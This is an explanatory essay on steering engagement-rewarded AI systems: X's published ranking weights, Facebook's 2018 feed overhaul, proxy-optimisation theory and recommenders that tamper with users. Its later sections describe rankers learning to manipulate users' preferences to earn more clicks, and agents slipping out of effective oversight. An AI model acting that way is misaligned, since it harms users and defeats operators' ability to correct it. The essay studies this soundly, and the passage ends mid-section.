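# Can operators still steer AI systems that are rewarded by human attention?

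## What it means to steer a system rewarded by human attention

People's reactions shape part of how many AI systems behave. A social media feed shows the posts that a model predicts the reader will like or answer. Some chat assistants learn from users' ratings, and a software agent that sells goods may repeat whichever offer brought in orders. An attention signal is a recorded reaction that a company uses to train a system, rank its outputs or choose between versions of it. Engagement is the total of these reactions that a product receives. Companies use engagement as a proxy, a quantity they can measure and optimise in place of something they want but cannot measure directly, such as whether an hour on the app was worth the user's time.

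The operator of such a system is the organisation or person with the authority and technical access to change or stop it. Steering here means seeing what the system does, changing it, and getting the intended effect. It depends on oversight, meaning that people monitor the system and intervene. An off switch is only a small part of steering, because a company that can shut a feed down may still be unable to make it better.

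### Feeds, assistants and agents

A feed ranker is a model that orders posts or videos by predicting how a user will react to each. Its attention signals include likes, comments, viewing time, mutes, blocks and reports. The model learns from past reactions, then uses its predictions to order posts every time someone opens the app. Operators can also run two versions side by side and keep the one that does better on the same signals.

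Chat assistants and companions (chatbots that people use mainly for company) usually have no list of posts to sort. Their signals are ratings, conversation length, and whether the person comes back the next day. A developer can train on these signals, as OpenAI did with thumbs-up data for a 2025 update of GPT-4o. It can also leave the training unchanged and release whichever candidate version users return to most. This selection is easy to overlook because engagement determines which model the public gets even if it appears nowhere in the training code.

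An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no approval of each step. For agents that post or sell to an audience, the signals are followers, replies and orders. These can influence an agent through training and through the developer's choice of which version to deploy. An agent that reads its own sales figures may also change its next offer mid-run, without retraining. *StoreBench* (2026), an environment for testing and training agents that run an online shop, weights business results at 0.7, reliability at 0.2 and continuity at 0.1 in its overall score. A developer who deploys the top scorer is therefore choosing mostly on business results, which in a shop depend largely on what customers do.

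### How a ranker scores a post

The ranker is the simplest of these systems to take apart. It first gathers candidates, since scoring every post on a network for every visitor would be hopeless. In the older published code of X (formerly Twitter), that means some 1,700 posts, according to Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. A model then predicts, for each candidate, the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, report it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, which is a number expressing how much that reaction should count. It adds the products and sorts the posts by their totals:

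score = Σ (weight of a reaction × predicted probability of that reaction)

Suppose post A has a 0.20 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a comment, while post B has a 0.08 chance of a like and a 0.03 chance of a comment. If a like has a weight of 1 and a comment a weight of 5, A scores 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 and B scores 0.08 + 0.15 = 0.23, so A ranks first. If the operator raises the comment weight to 10, A scores 0.30 and B scores 0.38, so B ranks first. The two posts tie at a comment weight of 6. The operator has changed only the comment weight, while the user's tastes and the model's predictions have stayed the same. Facebook adopted a point system of this general form in 2018.

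X's own weights are now public. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian-language report on the code that X released on 13 August 2026, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for sharing a copied link and −234 for a report to moderators. A reply counts ten times as much as a like, so on those two reactions alone post B would rank higher on X, with a score of 0.19 against 0.15. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the viewer reports post B would lower its score by 0.234, to below zero.

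Many people saw the large negative weight on reports and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a note to the code the next day correcting this. Each weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will react in a given way, not the number of reactions from other users. According to Antipov's account of the note, reports are on average more than a thousand times less likely than likes, so they would hardly affect the score if their weight were small.

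### The levers in X's 2026 code

X is the only major social network to have published parts of its recommendation code, according to Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026). That code is therefore the best available place to look for the controls an operator has. X first released code in 2023 and updated it in 2025. It published a new repository in January 2026 and made major additions to it in May and August.

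Weights are probably the easiest thing for operators to change. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a study of X's ranking, reports that a reply's weight was cut from 13.5 in the 2023 release to 5.0 in the August 2026 figures. This reduced a reply from 27 times the weight of a like to 10 times. Post B would still rank above post A, because it leads whenever a reply has more than six times the weight of a like. Operators seem to change weights often. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* noted of the 2023 code that platforms tend to adjust their ranking weights frequently, and that Twitter had already changed the published file once.

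Filters are a blunter means of control. The 15 May version of the new repository's documentation, *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), lists ten that act before scoring and two that act after it. The first ten remove duplicates, old posts, posts from blocked authors, posts containing muted words and the like. One of the other two removes spam and violent material. An operator can also write a filter for a single occasion. The August code contains one for Brazil's 2026 elections, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the repository. That reading deserves some caution, though its figures match Antipov's on the main weights.

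An operator's remaining options are to change the training data or the model. These changes take longer but have broader effects, because they alter the predictions themselves. An operator could exclude a kind of reaction it distrusts from the training data, or replace the predictor altogether. X replaced its predictor with Phoenix, which it adapted from Grok-1, a model by Elon Musk's company xAI. Phoenix is a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. Musk, who owns X, said that the feed had been "purely AI" since November 2025, Social Media Today reported.

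This change only partly replaced hand-written rules with AI. X's earlier repository, *the algorithm*, already described its main ranker as a neural network, and the new system kept the weighted sum. The main difference is in the inputs to the predictions. Engineers used to choose and compute the model's features, which are facts about a post, its author and its viewer. The old system had hundreds of these hand-made features, according to *X just open sourced its algorithm*, from the newsletter helloai. Phoenix instead takes in the user's history of likes, replies and shares, and learns from it which posts are relevant.

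This arguably makes fine adjustments harder for an operator. If a hand-made reputation score is holding newcomers back, an engineer can find that score and alter or delete it. A pattern that the transformer has learned from millions of histories can't be edited directly, so the operator must either retrain the model or correct its output afterwards. X does a good deal of the latter. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found a rule in the August code that can lift a little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place in the feed. Another rule multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75, and a third lowers the score of each further post by the same author.

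X says in its documentation that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", which is not literally true of the whole system. The filters, the weights and the adjustments after the sum are all hand-made, although they could count among the heuristics that X admits to keeping. The May version also fetches engagement counts, language codes and mutual-follow scores for each candidate, though it is unclear which of these reach the ranker. By August at the latest, the code included a clear counterexample, a mutual-follow feature that engineers chose and built into the score. When the viewer and the author follow each other, the code adds 15 to the reply weight of 5 for the author's original posts. X's narrower claim, further down in the same documentation, that there is no manual feature engineering "for content relevance" is much easier to defend.

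X published all this in stages, and some parts are still missing. The January release omitted the weight values, the training data, the trained model and any account of how advertisements enter the feed (PPC Land, 2026). In May X added a small pre-trained model that outsiders can run, some content classifiers and code for placing advertisements. In August it added the working weights, the visibility filters and the code that trains and serves Phoenix. X still withholds the Grok-based systems that predict whether a post breaks its rules because, it says, spammers would exploit them (Kumari, *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*). According to *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the release, X also left out the live model's trained parameters, the advertising auction and several severity cut-offs, which it replaced with the placeholder 9.99.

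Bekavac and Mayer traced the 2025 version of the older repository backwards from the finished timeline and found 13 points where the code depends on a model, service, list or setting that X had not released. Most of what decides filtering and ranking fell into their two least inspectable classes, where an auditor can at best see that the system makes a decision and what signals come out. Even a visible number may mislead, since the live system could override the default of 0.75 that the code gave for posts from strangers.

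Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it published. Musk promised in July 2026 to let third parties check this, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). X has since said that outside researchers trained and ran Phoenix before the August release, as ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) reported. That is evidence that the code works, but not that X's servers run it.

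All of this limits what the public can see. X can presumably look up all 13 missing items, so the operator may be able to continue an investigation where an auditor has to stop.

### Three tests of steering

To steer such a system, an operator must first be able to see how it behaves, and access to the code is not enough. An engineer can see from a reply weight of 5 how much X values a predicted reply, but not whether the replies are friendly conversation or quarrels. Somebody has to study the feeds that people actually receive to find that out. A study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* did so from outside and found that X's algorithm put engagement above all else, as 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reported. The algorithm learned what users hated and showed them more of it, although nothing in the published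 formula specifies that result.

The next question is whether the operator can change the behaviour, which takes both authority and technical means. The means vary with the system. X can edit a weight. The maker of a chat assistant can roll back to an earlier version if it has kept that version in working order. If an agent has already sent messages or taken orders, its operator can stop further actions but may not be able to undo those.

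The hardest test to pass is whether a change has the intended effect. When X published its code in January 2026, Musk called the algorithm "dumb" and said that it needed "massive improvements", as Engadget reported. Few operators have more control than Musk, but he still wasn't getting the feed he wanted. One reason may be that changing a weight does not always change the outcome, as with the cut in X's reply weight and posts A and B. Similarly, when *StoreBench* lowered the weight on business results from 0.7 to 0.5 and doubled the weight on reliability, the top four models and the last-placed model kept their ranks. A developer hoping the change would lead to a more dependable agent would have deployed the same one. The other reason is that people adapt. The Knight First Amendment Institute warned in 2023 that users could exploit published weights, and a feed that rewards replies gives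 every author a motive to provoke them.

### Two senses of losing control

In discussions of AI risk, "loss of control" mainly refers to something more drastic than a disappointing feed. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert assessment backed by many governments, applies the term to a hypothetical case in which at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control and regaining control may be expensive or even impossible. This wording comes from a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Experts disagree widely on how likely this is, and some call it implausible. The report also describes autonomous systems as especially risky because they make it harder for people to step in and limit the damage, according to heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*.

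By that definition, X's feed is under control, because its staff can change the reply weight and nothing in the ranker works to stop them. If the feed keeps promoting quarrels, it is because people have not noticed, or have noticed and prefer the revenue, or fear what a rival would do with the users they lost. This is the other sense of losing control, in which people could correct the system but do not. Engineers would have to contain or redesign a system that resists correction, but better containment would not help where the problem lies in the operator's incentives, attention or legal duties.

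The line between the two is less clear with agents. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) compare an agent that escapes its environment and gathers resources with an authorised agent that works inside an institution and optimises beyond what its operators intended. Today's AI systems already have the capabilities that the authorised agent would need. As it proves useful, people check its output less critically, lose track of what it has done and hand over decisions that they never meant to give away. At first they could correct it but don't. Later they may no longer know enough about its work to correct it, even though it has never resisted them. Bollinger and colleagues argue that, to catch this, monitors have to watch how people respond to the agent as well as what the agent does.

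## The view that companies can steer and choose not to

If people could correct a system but don't, the simplest explanation is that they prefer it as it is. On this view, staff who learn what their weights reward and don't change them have chosen to keep them, and talk of lost control mostly excuses that choice.

Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta) who had copied internal documents and given them to Congress, told a US Senate subcommittee in October 2021 that the company's leaders knew how to make its products safer and refused because they put profits first. She granted that platforms have limited control over what their users write, but said they have "one hundred percent control" over their algorithms, so the law should hold them responsible for what they choose to amplify. The transcript appears in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Protecting Kids Online* (2023).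 The computer scientist Laura Edelson makes a milder argument in *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, which says that business models drive the design of feeds and that the safest choices are sometimes not the most profitable.

The Associated Press report by Ortutay (2021), *Facebook internal documents show a company struggling to protect users*, described Haugen's documents differently, opening with the claim that Facebook the company was losing control of Facebook the product. Haugen had already answered that claim at the hearing, when a senator asked her whether Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was in effect the chief designer of the algorithm. She replied that he had built a company in which "the metrics make the decision", and that this was itself a decision. He held more than 55% of the voting shares, so nobody inside the company could have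 stopped him from making a different one.

*How Facebook got addicted to spreading misinformation* (Hao, 2021) reports Krishna Gade's account of how Facebook tested and monitored its models. Gade managed engineering for News Feed from 2016 to 2018. A team tried each new model on a small share of users and discarded it if engagement fell too far. After launch, engineers received an alert every few days when likes or comments were down, and then looked for the cause. Someone had to decide that a fall in comments deserved an alert, and they could have set one for a rise in insults too, though that would have been much harder to measure.

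If companies can steer and choose not to, there should be cases where staff found a change that reduced some harm and leaders rejected it even though they knew it worked. The best-documented possible case comes from Facebook's 2018 overhaul of the News Feed.

### How Facebook set the weights

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook fell through 2017, and the number of original posts had been falling for years. Staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook altogether, Hagey and Horwitz reported in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*, a 2021 Wall Street Journal article based on Haugen's documents. The company responded with the point system of 2018, built on a new metric called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI).

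The team had little more than a month to decide on the points, according to a December 2017 internal note described in Metz's 2021 CNN article, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used experiments in which some posts got slightly more likes or comments than usual to predict how many more posts the people who wrote them would write. The points therefore depended partly on what people valued and partly on what would get them to post again.

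A like earned 1 point. A reaction emoji, or a reshare with no added text, earned 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare earned 30. (Metz reports 15 points for a reply to an event invitation, while Hagey and Horwitz report 30.) Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers, so a significant comment from a stranger was worth 9 points.

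A comment counted as "significant" if it had at least five different tokens (roughly, words). "What a lovely picture of you" and "You should be ashamed of yourself" would both have earned the full 30 points. Haugen complained to the Senate Commerce Committee that bullying or hate speech in the comments still counted as meaningful under this system.

Facebook did not base the weights on the survey alone. Many respondents placed little value on reshares of their posts, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends, but Facebook gave a reshare with added text as many points as a substantial comment. Jenna Burrell of the research group Data & Society told Metz that the work looked quite limited, since the note did not mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. A Facebook spokeswoman answered that the metric was based on significant research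 and that the company had run three tests on a subset of users before launch. She also denied that it was a "sea change", saying that the ranking had already taken likes, comments and shares into account.

In January 2018, Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but to find that time more valuable, and he cited research suggesting that chatting with friends was better for well-being than passively watching videos. In training videos and memos, Facebook also gave staff a commercial reason, the decline in engagement. The two motives could coexist, and an employee in one of the videos linked them by arguing that people would probably leave the app if it was bad for them.

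### What the new feed rewarded

The change went fairly well at first by the company's own measures. Hagey and Horwitz reported that, in tests in August 2018, it had slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of people using Facebook each day. They also reported a fall in time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted. According to a later internal note that Metz saw, revenue and time spent looking at News Feeds rose during 2018. Perhaps time in the feed rose while time elsewhere on Facebook fell, but neither report reconciles the two findings.

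Facebook's data scientists surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018 and found that many thought their feeds had got worse. As the company had hoped, people did find posts from close friends and relatives more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But according to Hagey and Horwitz, this benefit was smaller than the harm caused by the weight given to reshares and comments.

One reason is that the people who write for the feed had changed what they wrote. Facebook had foreseen that publishers would lose traffic. In the first half of 2018, BuzzFeed's traffic fell by 13% and Breitbart's by 46%, according to the data firm Comscore. Facebook seems to have given less thought to what publishers would do to win the traffic back. That autumn BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, wrote to a senior Facebook official that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts and put his staff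 under pressure to make bad content. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that almost all white people are "guilty of saying", which had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race.

Peretti's business depended on Facebook traffic, so he had an interest in complaining. But Facebook's own staff found some support for his complaint. Their analysis in November 2018 showed that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, as did posts linking to 13 other popular publishers and sites. This correlation doesn't show that the comments caused the clicks, since a provocative headline could attract both. Either way, a publisher who wanted clicks had a reason to be provocative.

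Political parties learned the same lesson. In April 2019, two Facebook researchers reported that one Polish party had shifted from an even split between positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that its social media team blamed the ranking change. The figure is the team's own estimate, and the team had a motive to blame the ranking change rather than itself. This would be weak evidence alone, but parties in Spain, Taiwan and India made similar complaints. The Spanish parties told the researchers that they had tried to attack their opponents less harshly, but in the end they used what worked.

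Hagey and Horwitz also cite research on Spain by the security firm Constella Intelligence, which found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics and society rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. This is weaker evidence about the ranking change than it seems, because the period began before the change, during a national crisis that could account for much of the rise.

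### The fixes that staff proposed

Facebook therefore knew by spring 2019 that people were blaming the new ranking for an angrier feed. Its integrity team, which worked to limit harmful content, came up with several remedies.

One proposal at Facebook was to show people fewer "deep reshares", meaning posts that reach someone who is neither a friend nor a follower of the original author. Staff estimated that this could greatly reduce misinformation, according to Bloomberg News' *Facebook Hobbled Team Tasked With Stemming Harmful Content* (2021). Haugen said that Facebook rejected the idea because it would have left less content on the platform. Joe Osborne, a company spokesman, said that Facebook used the measure only rarely because it affects harmless posts as much as false ones. This is a fair objection, since jokes and appeals for missing cats can spread widely too. That drawback is easier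 to accept if the alternative is to wait for a classifier that can recognise every new falsehood.

A more precise remedy targeted "downstream MSI", the points a post could gain under the 2018 system for comments and shares that Facebook predicted it would get later as people reshared it. The integrity team proposed reducing these points, which gave an extra boost to posts likely to spread through long chains of people. In early tests on civic and health information, this helped to curb false content, and Facebook made the change for those two categories in spring 2020.

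Anna Stepanov, who led the team's work on the problem, then asked Zuckerberg to extend the change to other kinds of content. She wrote in an April 2020 memo, which Hagey and Horwitz quote, that he was open to testing the idea but doubted that Facebook could apply it broadly. She added: "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

This memo is the best evidence for the view. Staff had a working fix, the company was already using it for two kinds of content, and Zuckerberg's condition for extending it was that it must not noticeably lower MSI, the engagement metric. But the memo is Stepanov's summary of a meeting, and neither the fix's published benefit nor its effect on MSI is quantified. An outsider therefore can't tell how much engagement Zuckerberg was refusing to give up, or how much safer the feed would have been.

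Haugen gave a harsher account to the Senate Commerce Committee, saying that Zuckerberg had declined to remove downstream MSI even in countries at risk of violence if there was any effect on the overall metric. The milder account is probably more accurate, because the memo uses the word "material", which leaves room for a small loss, and Hagey and Horwitz write that Facebook was already making changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

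It is less certain why the metric mattered so much. Haugen and Horwitz tried to work it out from the minutes, and their best theory was that employees' bonuses depended on MSI, though Haugen stressed that this was only their interpretation. Hao found a similar incentive in interviews. Staff needed to complete projects to do well in their performance reviews, so they learned to drop any that their superiors resisted.

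Money was not the only motive. According to a complaint in an internal document from December 2020, reported by Bloomberg News, Facebook's Public Policy staff, who dealt with governments and politicians, commonly vetoed changes that would badly affect "politically sensitive actors". Osborne replied that the company also consulted its engineering, human rights and safety teams, among others, on its content rules. Political vetoes support the claim that Facebook made a choice, but they fit less well with Haugen's claim that it always chose profit.

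In August 2021, about 16 months after Stepanov's memo, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to the chance that someone would comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of ranking, said that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits. He could have said much the same in 2020, but by 2021 Facebook had been heavily criticised for its part in the attack on the US Capitol, and users it surveyed wanted less politics in their feeds. Facebook therefore seems to have delayed the change more because it lacked a reason to make it than because it lacked the means.

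The weight on the "angry" emoji had also fallen by then. It started at 5 points, like every other reaction emoji. Facebook later cut it to 1.5 and then planned to reduce it to zero from about October 2020. The staff who drafted that last cut had also considered 0.5, and Metz found that they consulted the communications department on whether zero or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public. This is a clear case of people choosing a weight. The published documents give no figure for whether the changes reduced anger in the feed.

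In 2017 Chris Cox, then Facebook's chief product officer, set up a group to study whether maximising engagement contributed to political polarisation. The group found a correlation and warned that reducing polarisation would mean losing some engagement. It described some of its own ideas as "antigrowth". Most of its proposals did not move forward, and the group disbanded. A former researcher told Hao that his team had proposed showing less gloomy content to users who seemed depressed, and that leaders hesitated over anything that reduced engagement. A Facebook spokesperson could find no documentation of that proposal.

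In a project from early 2021, Facebook surveyed users about which posts were "bad for the world" and trained a model to recognise such posts and push them down the feed. The first successful version reduced objectionable content, but people opened the app less often. Facebook responded by releasing a weaker version.

Haugen also told the Senate Commerce Committee that Facebook changed its settings before the 2020 election so that posts would spread less explosively. She said the company went back to the old settings after the vote and had to restore the safer ones on 6 January 2021, when rioters attacked the Capitol. She attributed the return to the old settings to a desire for growth, while Facebook had said that the safeguards raised questions of free speech. Neither explanation suggests that Facebook had difficulty changing the settings.

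### Facebook's reply

Facebook rejected the charge. Monika Bickert, its head of global policy management, told the Associated Press that the company had never put engagement before safety. In a statement that Ortutay quotes, Facebook said it had invested $13 billion in safety and had over 40,000 people working on it. It also objected that nobody could judge it fairly from a curated selection out of millions of documents.

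The last objection has some merit. Haugen chose what to copy, and someone who has lost faith in her employer may well copy more records of refusals than of quiet successes. Outsiders can't use her collection to work out how often Facebook turned down a good fix. But a handful of documents is enough to show that it happened, and Facebook's general denials do not explain the condition in Stepanov's memo.

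The spending figures do not disprove the charge either, because Facebook could spend heavily on finding harmful posts while its ranking pushed the same posts up. An internal report from October 2019 warned of this, according to Bloomberg News. The ranking amplified some posts hundreds of times, so even demoting them by 90% might leave them near the top of a user's feed. For example, if the ranking multiplies a post's reach by 300, then after a 90% cut the post still reaches 30 times as many people as it would have without amplification.

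Andy Stone, another spokesman, pointed out that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed, and that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions. He is surely right, but the change could still have made the feed angrier. Backstrom's reply is a stronger challenge to Haugen. He said that people will exploit any optimisation in some way, and that the integrity team's job was to find those cases and limit the damage. If so, even a well-meaning company can't know in advance everything its formula will reward.

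### How far the choice explains the feed

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist outside the company, reaches a similar conclusion in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023). He thinks engineers have very little control over the effects of their ranking, because these emerge from how the algorithm and its users respond to each other. In 2020, for example, Facebook cut the weight on reshares to 1.5 to undo some of the harm from the 2018 system, but the weight on comments stayed high. This would have given posts that provoked comments an even greater advantage, and divisive posts reliably provoke comments. Narayanan thinks it quite possible that this fix backfired just as the 2018 change had, though he adds that nobody can be sure without more internal documents.

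The 2018 change had a weak basis. A data scientist wrote in 2020 that teams had studied the earlier decline in engagement but "never really figured out why metrics declined". The teams suspected that people were seeing too much video and other professional content. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told Hagey and Horwitz that the company had hoped to bring people closer together but the platform had become too complex for it to understand how the change might backfire.

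Former employees have reasons to be kind to old colleagues, and ignorance is a convenient defence, but Facebook also failed to get results that it wanted. In April 2018 staff found that relying on MSI was reducing daily use of Facebook on Android phones in India. By the end of September the company had identified 11 countries where it mixed MSI with more video. Metz reported that in early 2019 its ranking team concluded that MSI no longer increased visits. Even a company that cared only about growth would have wanted to avoid these problems, so a lack of will cannot explain them.

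Facebook also did not always act as a single decision-maker. Haugen told the Senate Commerce Committee that the growth teams worked apart from the safety teams, and that new growth projects regularly undid hard-won safety measures. The October 2019 report warned that the feed was "becoming an arms race" between teams whose code worked at cross purposes. Zuckerberg could have reorganised the teams, so he bears responsibility for this too. But some of the harm came from decisions that nobody had compared with one another, rather than from a decision to accept it.

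Even the civic and health fix had a technical weakness, because reducing downstream MSI for civic posts only depended on recognising which posts were civic. Haugen testified that Facebook's systems did this so badly that 80 to 90% of such sensitive content kept the old treatment. The early tests may have shown that the fix worked on the posts it reached, but it seems to have missed most of the posts it was meant for.

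This weakness makes the refusal to go further look worse. Zuckerberg's condition stood in the way of applying the cut to every post, the only version of the fix that needed no classifier. That version would have worked equally well in languages that Facebook's systems did not cover. In Ethiopia, according to Haugen, those systems covered two of six languages.

Haugen's "one hundred percent control" is best read as a claim about authority and access: Facebook could change any weight it liked. She did not believe that anyone could predict all the results, and told the same hearing that these algorithms are very difficult to understand and pick up unintended biases. She was confident that the problems could be solved, whereas Edelson writes that nobody yet knows exactly how to make social media safer. The record fits a narrower claim than Haugen's, that Facebook could remove a particular cause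 of harm once its staff had found it, and sometimes declined to because of the cost. It is much harder to believe that Facebook could have had a friendly feed whenever it wanted one.

Facebook also caused some of its own inability to steer. Narayanan attributes this to two principles that he infers from the feed's design and from Haugen's documents. The engineers wanted the system to be neutral between all content that did not break or nearly break the rules, and they trusted the algorithm to discover what users wanted better than any person could. Both principles discouraged them from deciding what kinds of posts should do well. Facebook did make one such decision in 2018, when it gave extra weight to friends and family, but it left most of the rest to predicted reactions. A company that chooses to design its feed this way really will have few means of correcting it later.

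The same trust in numbers affects how a company judges what it would lose by making a fix. Platforms' side-by-side trials of two versions are usually short. According to Narayanan's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Facebook once found that sending more notifications increased engagement at first but reduced it over a year. A company relying on a short trial would have chosen the wrong policy even if it cared only about engagement. It could also reject a safety fix that reduces comments in the first weeks but keeps users from leaving months later. These trials also can't detect harm to a country's politics, because it affects both groups of users alike, as well as people who have never opened the app. Under Zuckerberg's condition, Facebook was comparing a loss it could measure within weeks with benefits it mostly couldn't measure.

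## The view that rewarding attention teaches a system to change its audience

Some researchers think that any company that optimises for attention would run into trouble similar to Facebook's with its 2018 metric. They argue that an attention signal leaves out much of what people care about, and that people will eventually lose the rest if a system pushes the signal hard enough. They add that the system can also raise its score by changing the people who produce the signal. If they are right, an operator with good intentions and full access to the weights could still lose control of the system, because the operator judges it by reactions that it has helped to shape.

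### When a proxy stops helping

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the first part of this argument. In the model, a person wants more of each of several attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so past a certain point one attribute can grow only if another shrinks. The person gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of these attributes, and the machine keeps raising the proxy for as long as it can.

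One of their examples is a feed whose four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity, and community well-being. The feed's true value is the sum of the four. Their squares may add up to at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and limited screen space. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because diversity is costly to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure.

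Suppose that the feed starts in chronological order, with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue, and that no attribute can fall below zero. Optimising the proxy could then take it through these states:

| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
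| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation first raises the true value from 16 to 20, as the designers hoped. The true value then falls to 14.1, below where it started, while the proxy keeps rising. An operator who watched only the proxy would see steady progress throughout.

The loss in this example is modest because the attributes cannot fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that it can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. Formally, the set of possible states at least as good as any given level must be compact (closed and bounded). Second, at least one attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall low enough. If both conditions hold, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually causes this damage, whichever attributes it includes.

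Diminishing returns are a common way to meet the first condition. In the model, an attribute's sensitivity is roughly how much value a little more of it adds for the resources it takes up. In the feed, this is 1 divided by twice the attribute's level. Revenue therefore starts with a sensitivity of 0.5 and well-being with about 0.07, so trading some well-being for revenue increases total value at first. Past the midpoint, the same trade reduces total value, but the proxy has no term that reflects the loss.

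The theorem assumes a machine that never stops optimising, but real rankers are limited by the posts available and by their own errors. It also doesn't show how soon the decline begins, so it can't settle whether Facebook's 2018 feed was past its best point. An operator might avoid the decline by stopping early. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among several works that discuss limiting optimisation for this reason. But to know when to stop, the operator would have to measure the attributes that were too hard to measure in the first place.

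The model also shows how an operator could stay in control. The operator can regularly check the state of the world and update the proxy to include the most sensitive attributes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this improves matters at every step if the machine changes the world slowly compared with how often the operator checks. The machine must also be efficient, meaning that it never reduces an omitted attribute without raising the proxy. If it can waste resources freely, the safest policy in the model is to switch it off at once.

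Facebook did revise its proxy, but publishers and parties had adapted to the 2018 weights well before the changes it made in 2020.

The model also makes things easier for the operator because its machine can change the world but not what the person wants. A social media feed, however, reaches the people whose wants define success, often many times a day.

### Changing the people who produce the signal

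In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell claims that the algorithms that choose social media content change people as well as adjusting to their tastes. To get more clicks over the long term, he writes, they "learn to manipulate humans to make them more predictable in their clicking behaviour".

A predictable reader can bring a ranker more clicks because the ranker chooses which posts the reader sees. If a reader clicks on half of all posts, whatever the subject, the ranker can't raise that rate by choosing different posts. If the same reader comes to click on 80% of angry political posts and on almost nothing else, the ranker can show angry political posts and get clicks on 80% of them. A reader who never clicks on anything is also predictable, but no choice of posts will get clicks from that reader.

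A ranker in this position has an influence incentive, meaning it gets more reward by changing people's preferences or judgements than by serving them as they are. For example, a user might visit a feed for ten rounds. Posts that suit the user's present taste get 0.5 clicks a round. Provocative posts get only 0.3 at first, but after three rounds of them the user develops a taste for provocation, and such posts get 0.8 from then on.

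| Rounds counted | Clicks from serving present taste | Clicks from provocative posts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 6.5 |

A learner that looks one round ahead expects 0.5 from serving the user's present taste and 0.3 from provocation, so it serves the present taste. Over ten rounds the totals are 5 and 6.5, so a learner that looks that far ahead chooses provocation. The two strategies tie at five rounds, and any longer horizon favours changing the user. The learner can arrive at this manipulation without anyone programming it or even thinking of it, provided it counts clicks over a long enough period and has tried provocative posts on the same people for long enough to find that they earn more clicks.

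The arithmetic alone doesn't show that the change is bad. If the posts were about jazz, the same figures could describe someone acquiring a taste that they will be glad of for years. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) argues that telling a good change from a bad one requires knowing people's preferences about their own preferences. One of its authors dislikes mushrooms but wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that got him to like mushrooms would be helping him, while one that gave a dieter a stronger craving for fast food would not.

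Proposals to penalise a ranker for shifting preferences might block welcome changes, such as a new taste for jazz, along with harmful ones, such as growing anger. Asking people about their deeper wishes is not completely safe either. Ashton and Franklin admit that a recommender could change those wishes too, and the user would then approve of the shift in tastes.

### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied how this incentive arises in recommenders that use reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. They call it "user tampering" when such a recommender manipulates users' opinions through its suggestions to increase long-term engagement.

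In one example, two students, Alice and Bob, have each clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender's records of them are identical, but if it now offers both an article on federal politics, Alice is more likely to read it. A model of the recommender therefore has to include each user's interests, which are missing from the recommender's records.

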